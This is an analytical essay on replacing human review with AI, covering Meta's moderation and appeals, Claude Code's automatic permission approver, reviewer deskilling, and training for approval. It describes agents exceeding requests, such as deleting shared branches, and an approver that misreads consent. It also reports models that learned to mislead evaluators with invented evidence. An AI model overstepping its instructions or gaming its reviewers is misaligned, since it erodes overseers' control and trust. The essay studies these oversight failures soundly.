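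In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new arrangement was not working well. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays their complaints that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Others described "skeleton teams", though accounts of the same interviews differ on their size. Dupré writes that some had half or two-thirds of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com, says that layoffs had cut some by half or two-thirds.

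The bdnews24.com article also gives figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can count only the cases it hears about, so some of the increase may be because more people know to contact it. The totals also don't separate AI mistakes from human mistakes or from correct decisions, so they are a good reason to investigate Meta's systems but not a measure of their accuracy.

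### What Meta's accuracy figures leave open

Meta has replied to its critics that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average, while finding 10% more violations. These figures could be accurate even if users are right that wrongful removals have become more common.

Suppose moderators review a batch of posts, correctly removing 700 and wrongly removing 100. An AI system that matched Meta's figures might do better on both counts, correctly removing 770 and wrongly removing 87. But software is much cheaper than people, so the company may decide to check more posts. If the system reviewed twice as many posts of the same kind, it would wrongly remove 174, which is 74% more than the moderators did.

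Meta's published statements do not say who decided what counted as a mistake. Specialists could have reviewed a random sample without knowing whether a person or a model had made each decision, which would be strong evidence. If ordinary moderators judged the decisions instead, the test would count any errors the model had learned from them as correct. Meta could also have counted successful appeals, which would leave out everyone who did not appeal. A 13% difference is small enough that the choice of standard might matter a great deal.

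Meta has also not said publicly which languages the tests covered. It said in March that the new systems can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they may be much less accurate in some languages than in others. The AI could make fewer mistakes than people overall and still make more in some languages. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and the AI makes 20% fewer on nine-tenths of the test posts but 50% more on the remaining tenth, which is in other languages. Its total would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 of the human total, or 13% fewer mistakes.

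The average may hide similar differences between types of content. In March, Meta said an early system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the later tests used the same measure and included that category, the improvement elsewhere must have averaged less than 13%, and results in some categories may have got worse.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites a Financial Times report that Meta had been using Google's Gemini and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the 13% and 10% figures for that report in June, and in November it repeated them as the result of its "latest tests". The two models might perform equally well, or the tests might date from before the switch. Results for each model, language and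 type of violation would be far more useful than one average.

### What appeals can correct

Appeals are valuable because users start them, regardless of how confident the software was. A person who decides an appeal can catch an error that the software made with high confidence.

Meta and its users disagree about how often people review appeals. In March the company said that people would continue to "play a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English through accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud, and rejected an appeal a week later with the message "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let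 a person review appeals.

Constantin also describes how Athenia Rodney's organisation had its accounts hacked and then banned over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. A Meta spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. The five cases are therefore not evidence against the newer AI models, but they do suggest that the appeals process was failing to correct serious mistakes.

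People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes. Someone whose income depends on an account will try harder to get a post restored than someone whose joke was removed. Some users do not understand the appeals process or are afraid to draw attention to themselves. If a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people, its author may never learn there is anything to appeal.

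This makes the reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, hard to interpret. In the following invented example, a platform removes 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 broke no rule. Human reviewers decide every appeal correctly, while the AI judge detects only a tenth of the mistaken removals appealed to it.

| How appeals work | Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Posts restored | Reversal rate |
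|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, and appealing is easy | 300 | 450 | 300 | 40% |
| People decide, but appealing is difficult | 100 | 150 | 100 | 40% |
| An AI judge with similar blind spots decides | 300 | 450 | 30 | 4% |

The platform's error rate is 10% in all three rows. Making appeals difficult prevents 200 corrections but leaves the reversal rate unchanged. Letting the AI judge decide lowers the reversal rate to 4%, which a company could easily present as evidence that its first decisions had become more accurate.

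The AI judge would uphold 270 wrong removals. If the company added these to its training data as confirmed violations, it would train the next model to repeat the mistakes. To detect this, the company would have to have people review a random sample of the rejected appeals. They would also need to review a sample of removals that nobody appealed, because even in the best row, 700 of the 1,000 mistakes are never appealed.

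### Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how far companies can automate appeals. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to let users challenge removals, reduced visibility, account suspensions and certain other decisions. Challenges must be free and available for at least six months. People who reported a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up, so complaints can reveal violations the platform missed as well as wrongful removals.

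Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This rule applies only to complaints, so software may still remove the post without human involvement. The Hansons ran their business from Portugal. If the Act covered their complaint and software alone rejected it, Meta would seem to have broken this rule, but public accounts do not show whether an employee was involved.

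The word "supervision" is open to interpretation. It could mean that a qualified person reads and decides each complaint, or that an employee approves hundreds of an AI judge's recommendations a day. The preamble to the Act refers to human review where platforms use automated means, which supports a stricter reading. But even a person who reads every complaint may add little if they see the AI's recommendation first and have only seconds to assess it.

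Other parts of the Act may help outsiders find out. Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of complaints they receive, the number of decisions they reverse, and indicators of their automated tools' accuracy. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This could partly answer the question about languages that Meta's averages leave open, though not for Turkish or Swahili. Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but they are made by people the platform does not employ.

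### The Oversight Board's position

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, supports using language models in moderation, with conditions. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responds to the March announcement. The co-chairs thought the models could reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and improve moderation in languages that platforms have neglected. They also warned about bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and argued for independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions.

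Aswad and colleagues also want regular audits of the systems' performance, so that Meta can retrain them with human input. This would help correct mistakes, but Meta would need new cases for each audit because it would have trained the systems on the old ones.

The Oversight Board is still working out its position. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, and it asked the public how platforms should send cases to people, handle appeals and audit the models. This access could make the guidance much better informed than outside criticism, but other researchers cannot check the Board's conclusions unless Meta publishes more of the evidence.

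### Moderators' psychological harm

The strongest argument for automating moderation may be the harm the work does to moderators. Sarah Tegge, one of the striking TikTok moderators, told Zimmermann and Davies that sleep problems were practically an "occupational hazard" and that people lasted three or four years on average. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators at one company were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators have described watching beheadings and the sexual abuse of children, and they often have to watch to the end to tell which rule a video breaks. Blurring images or removing their colour may help, but a recent Australian study cast doubt on how well these techniques work.

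Where software can reliably recognise graphic material, it is hard to justify making someone watch it. This argument for automation is much weaker for appeals over a business account wrongly banned for fraud, a satirical post or a screenshot of a slur. Reviewing these appeals may be tedious or unpleasant, but it seldom requires watching someone die, and human judgment of context is most useful in such cases. A company could therefore automate the review of much of the graphic material and still pay people to decide appeals.

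Automated moderation also relies on work that harmed people, who had to label disturbing material before models could learn to recognise it. A 2023 Time investigation found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme content used to train an earlier version of ChatGPT. Moderators who lose their jobs may still suffer psychological effects from the work after the company has begun saving money, which is part of why the Berlin strikers asked for so much severance pay.

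Checking moderation software would expose people to far less violent and graphic content than moderating without it. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for such content. If 5% of those removals were mistakes, a random sample of 2,000, or one removed post in 10,000, would normally be enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. Separate samples of the same size for 50 languages would come to 100,000 posts, or 0.5% of the removals. Companies should still give these reviewers short shifts, proper psychological care and decent pay.

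## Coding agents: from permission prompts to an automatic approver

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can make mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, so many coding agents ask the user before they act. This request is called a permission prompt, and refusing one is a correction.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). In March 2026, Anthropic added a mode in which an AI judge makes these decisions instead (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August this automatic approver became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and Anthropic has since extended it to every plan. Users can still switch back to manual prompts. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode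 in production* (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### How the approver works

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work on their own machine. Claude finds branches on the team's shared server and issues a command to delete those that match a pattern. With manual prompts, the developer would see this command and could refuse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this example from the company's log of incidents. The automatic approver should block the command because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

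Most actions go through these steps:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or always require a prompt.
2. It lets through actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the approver, whose first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking.
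4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision.

The approver reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands Claude proposes to run. It does not read Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain hostile instructions. It then judges whether the user authorised the action. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch, but a request to "force-push this branch" does.

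After a block, Claude receives a reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. The approver switches back on once the user approves the next action. Because this fallback depends on blocks, a dangerous action that the approver allows doesn't trigger a prompt.

### What the human corrections were used for

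Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request, and either an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The company tuned the approver's first stage to miss fewer of these cases, accepting more false alarms. It then used the same cases to report how often the whole approver missed a dangerous action. The cases also influenced the design, because the approver did worse on them when it could read Claude's messages and the results of its commands.

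At the time, the approver was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model working from written instructions, and Anthropic does not say that it trained the model's weights on these refusals. The refusals therefore influenced the approver much less directly than reviewers' verdicts influenced Pinterest's filter, but they still helped Anthropic replace the permission prompts that had produced them.

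| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Dangerous actions missed (52 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage prevented about 810 false alarms, but it also let through about five dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes), and the approver took this as permission for a force-push.

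### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the automatic approver with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. The approver judged the same commands.

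| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the approver blocked 89%. Of the 116 commands that the approver wrongly allowed, the testers blocked 6. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the approver's, so the errors seem to be somewhat correlated. Adding these testers as a second check after the approver would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

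People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. Repetition seems to explain the drop, although Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

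The testers' score was probably lower because they worked in an environment built for the study. They had no files of their own to lose, little reason to read each prompt, and less of the knowledge that makes a developer's review useful, such as which database holds the customers' records. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. I expect developers would do better than 13.6% on their own projects, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

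Human reviewers did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised 18 actions in a simulated working day, 7 of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Those asked about each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, approving 96 of 238. The two experiments used different kinds of action, so comparing them directly is risky. But more than a third of the actions here were bad and the whole task was short, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who has already approved dozens of harmless commands.

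In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the approver is better than making people click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Habitual review and careful review

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only dangerous actions would approve 99.9% of prompts.

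Users are much more critical of the plans Claude can present before it edits anything, rejecting 39% of them. Some of this difference must arise because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes to it. Even so, the rate suggests that many users do engage when Claude shows them something they can judge as a whole.

Surveys give better evidence that careless approval is common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of the developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% did. Reading the finished code carefully doesn't replace checking the commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

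Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, but these answers suggest that not all manual review is reflexive clicking.

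Whether the approver is an improvement depends on what it replaces. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for those users almost any competent approver would be safer. Anthropic concedes that the approver is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The tester study compares the approver with habitual review and does not measure what happens when a careful developer hands over a project they know well.

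Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the approver. But users choose which mode to use. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

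### How much the 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 of 52 cases. With so few, chance alone could move the figure a long way. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p̂ from n cases, the Wilson interval, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The approver missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions, or about 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 600 cases to estimate a rate near 17% to within three percentage points.

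The 9–30% interval also assumes that the cases were new to the approver, but Anthropic had tuned the first stage on them. That stage's 6.6% miss rate may be low partly because it was fitted to these 52 cases. If it missed fresh cases at twice that rate, or 13.2%, and the second stage still cleared about 11% of flagged actions, the whole approver would miss 13.2% + 0.11 × 86.8%, or about 23%. This calculation is only an illustration, and the true effect might be much smaller.

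The 52 cases are also not a random sample of dangerous actions. Each was recorded because an employee noticed the danger and refused, or because a later check caught it. If employees missed as much as the paid testers did, they would have refused only about one dangerous action in seven, and probably the more obvious ones.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81%, but it deliberately used requests with unclear limits, which are much harder to judge than ordinary use. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the approver on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. After Anthropic strengthened the approver, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These attacks were separate from the tuning, but they were synthetic, so the results reveal little about how often the approver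 misreads an ordinary user's consent.

By late November the approver's default model had changed to Sonnet 5, so even a precise figure for the Sonnet 4.6 version might no longer apply. Anthropic says it will keep expanding the set of real cases.

### Where new refusals will come from

The original cases depended on employees seeing prompts and refusing some of them. Anthropic now uses the approver by default for its own work with Claude Code, so its employees see far fewer prompts. Users elsewhere still correct the approver, but mostly when it blocks too much. They can open a list of recent denials and tell Claude to retry an action, add a rule that allows a command, or report a false alarm.

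In an invented run of 10,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones, an approver with the miss and false-alarm rates that Anthropic reported would block 40 harmless actions and about 17 dangerous ones, and allow about 3 dangerous ones. The user may notice the 40 false alarms because they interrupt the work, but nothing draws attention to the 3 misses unless they cause visible damage. Developers who tuned the approver on users' complaints alone would therefore get plenty of evidence for loosening it and almost none for tightening it.

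Users can interrupt an agent even when the approver has blocked nothing, which provides another human signal. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. An interruption can catch something the approver allowed, though possibly too late, but it can also have nothing to do with danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone would have to separate the interruptions about danger from the rest before using them to test the approver.

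Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, such as those that send code to a shared server, and some people still work in manual mode. If Anthropic also ran the approver in the background on the same actions and compared its answers with the users', their refusals could reveal actions it would have wrongly approved. But these users would not be typical, and Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

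Cursor faced a similar shortage when it built its own approver, Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how the company reduced about 12 hours of its developers' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples. The worst actions were too rare in normal use, so Cursor generated synthetic ones. Like planted errors, synthetic cases mostly cover dangers people already know about. Cursor also had to relabel or rebuild its test set when it changed what the approver should recognise. Auto-review now interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

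A company could collect new real cases by paying developers to review some of their own agents' actions before seeing the approver's verdict. The reviews would have to include actions the approver allowed, sessions would have to be short enough that people stayed careful, and some of the answers would have to be kept out of tuning. In the invented run, only about 3 of nearly 10,000 allowed actions were dangerous, so reviewers would find more of them by concentrating on deletions, changes to shared systems and other commands where the user's consent was unclear.

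## What happens to reviewers' skill and attention

Paying developers to review their agents' actions works only if they can still recognise a dangerous command after months of leaving that job to software. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave reasons to doubt that people keep such skills. It discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where engineers had automated what they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

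### Bainbridge's argument

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sets the output swinging around the target. Someone who has spent years watching the controller may perform like a beginner again. Yet they take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to control, and they have to act before they know what has been happening. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

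The operator also has difficulty checking the controller's decisions, since the company installed the controller because it decides better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

The same could happen to reviewers whose corrections train the system they check. Its errors become rarer, and more of the cases in their queue are ambiguous.

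"Deskilling" is often used for three different problems. Reviewers' attention can lapse within a session, and a break may restore it. Their skill can fade over months, and only practice is likely to bring it back. Newcomers may never acquire the skill, because software has taken over the cases they would have learned on. A fall in the number of errors caught could come from any of these, so a manager can't tell from the fall alone which remedy to use.

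### Attention within a session

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 work showing that even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands showed a similar decline, blocking a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on.

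Reviewers can be frustrated as well as bored. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to overmark, or ensuring that borderline cases got a fair grade. This is evidence about motivation more than accuracy, but reviewers who find the work pointless are unlikely to do it well for long.

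### Loss of skill over months

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association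 between AI exposure and lower detection remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and the clinics' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested this extra work might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Detection also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

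Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. Lapses of attention seem a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

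van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When software reliably finds growths, doctors may practise finding them less and concentrate on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

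A larger study from Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian figures below count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their levels are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

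| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI was introduced (Poland) or removed (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, because the 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect might disappear once doctors stop using AI.

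A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. But doctors may have improved with three more years of experience, which could have hidden a loss.

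*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Together, the colonoscopy results make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. But they provide little evidence about what happens after software has done nearly all the work for several years.

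### Newcomers who never learn

Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. This may be the most serious of the three problems, but it is the hardest to study, because the harm might not appear until the experienced staff retire.

The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while using AI, but their later unaided performance was almost the same as before, after adjusting for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This suggests that the software helped them while they used it but had no measurable lasting effect on their skill. The estimate is rough because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase and the odds ratio does not adjust for differences between patients. All seven had also done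 at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Doctors who have used AI since their first day might turn out quite differently, and the Japanese study does not fill this gap because it excluded examinations by novices.

### How weak review gets into the training data

If tired reviewers only let more errors through, the damage would stop at those cases. But developers also train on approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could make later review worse:

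1. A reviewer who is tired or has lost track of the agent's work approves quickly, perhaps because the explanation is fluent.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success.
3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
4. That output gives reviewers less reason to think hard, so their judgment weakens further.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. When it lists every step, reviewers reject 60 of the flawed plans and approve everything else, for an approval rate of 94%. When it writes smooth summaries instead, they reject only 20, and the rate rises to 98%. A developer who trains the agent for approval will teach it to write the summaries, even though reviewers then approve 40 more flawed plans.

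Researchers have evidence for some of these links but not for the whole loop. The Claude Code testers approved more dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and Cursor and GitHub train models on what users accept. Researchers dispute whether training for approval makes errors harder to spot, and nobody seems to have directly measured whether easy-to-approve output then makes reviewers worse at their job. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk but do not test it. They suggest that developers check whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

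### An experiment on training for approval

The best-known test of the disputed link used small models that are now old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators chose between two possible answers within three minutes, after reading the model's answer and argument. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

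The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how evaluators tested code. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model if its code passed the two easiest tests.

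| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In one story setting, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually check for.

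Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the training code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, concluded that bugs had made the set-up unrealistic. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was not given the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

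Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preferences setting with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their only doubt is whether the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal training.

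The original human results still show that people can become much worse at judging a model's answers after the model is trained, but they are no longer good evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The danger is probably greatest when raters lack the time or knowledge to recognise a correct answer, because training then rewards little except persuasiveness.

### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep reviewers alert and skilled, and call for studies of how well these methods work. One is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This stops the AI's answer from influencing theirs and lets them practise forming a judgment. It also takes as long as doing the task without AI, so an organisation that required it for every case would lose most of the time it hoped to save. Requiring it for a small share of cases would be practical, though people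 may rush the decision if they know the AI's answer is coming next.

Planting known errors measures whether reviewers are paying attention, and the chance of meeting one may keep them alert. But a few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. Planting errors can also change how attentive reviewers are. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases and the organisation plants ten more per 1,000, reviewers meet errors 11 times as often, and they might be less alert without the planted ones. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Organisations can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that tests occur and revealing each one afterwards.

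Breaks and rotation are sensible remedies for lapses of attention, but rotation doesn't keep reviewers' skills from fading unless they do some of the work unaided. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. Some operators wanted more practice than their employers wanted them to have. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

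van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, and separate checks of how well doctors perform with and without it. The separate checks are easier to justify on current evidence than any particular amount of practice. The Polish clinics did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the period after its introduction. If AI caused the fall in detection, then doing nearly half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it. Practice may need feedback, such as a second examination of the same case that shows what the person missed.

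### Will people adapt, or stop needing the skill?

One objection is that people will learn to supervise AI, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that someone using a search engine only has to read a page, while someone supervising an agent has to decide whether to authorise one step of a long plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The reply is reasonable, but the Norwegian and Japanese results give the objection some support, at least for a task where AI does one well-defined thing and the doctor still does the rest.

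Others argue that better systems will make the old skill unnecessary. Few people regret losing the ability to do long division quickly, and if software finds more adenomas than doctors do, patients may be better off even if unaided doctors get worse. The answer depends on how often the software is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If unaided detection falls by 6.0 points and AI is available for a share s of examinations, the overall change is

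8.1s − 6.0(1 − s),

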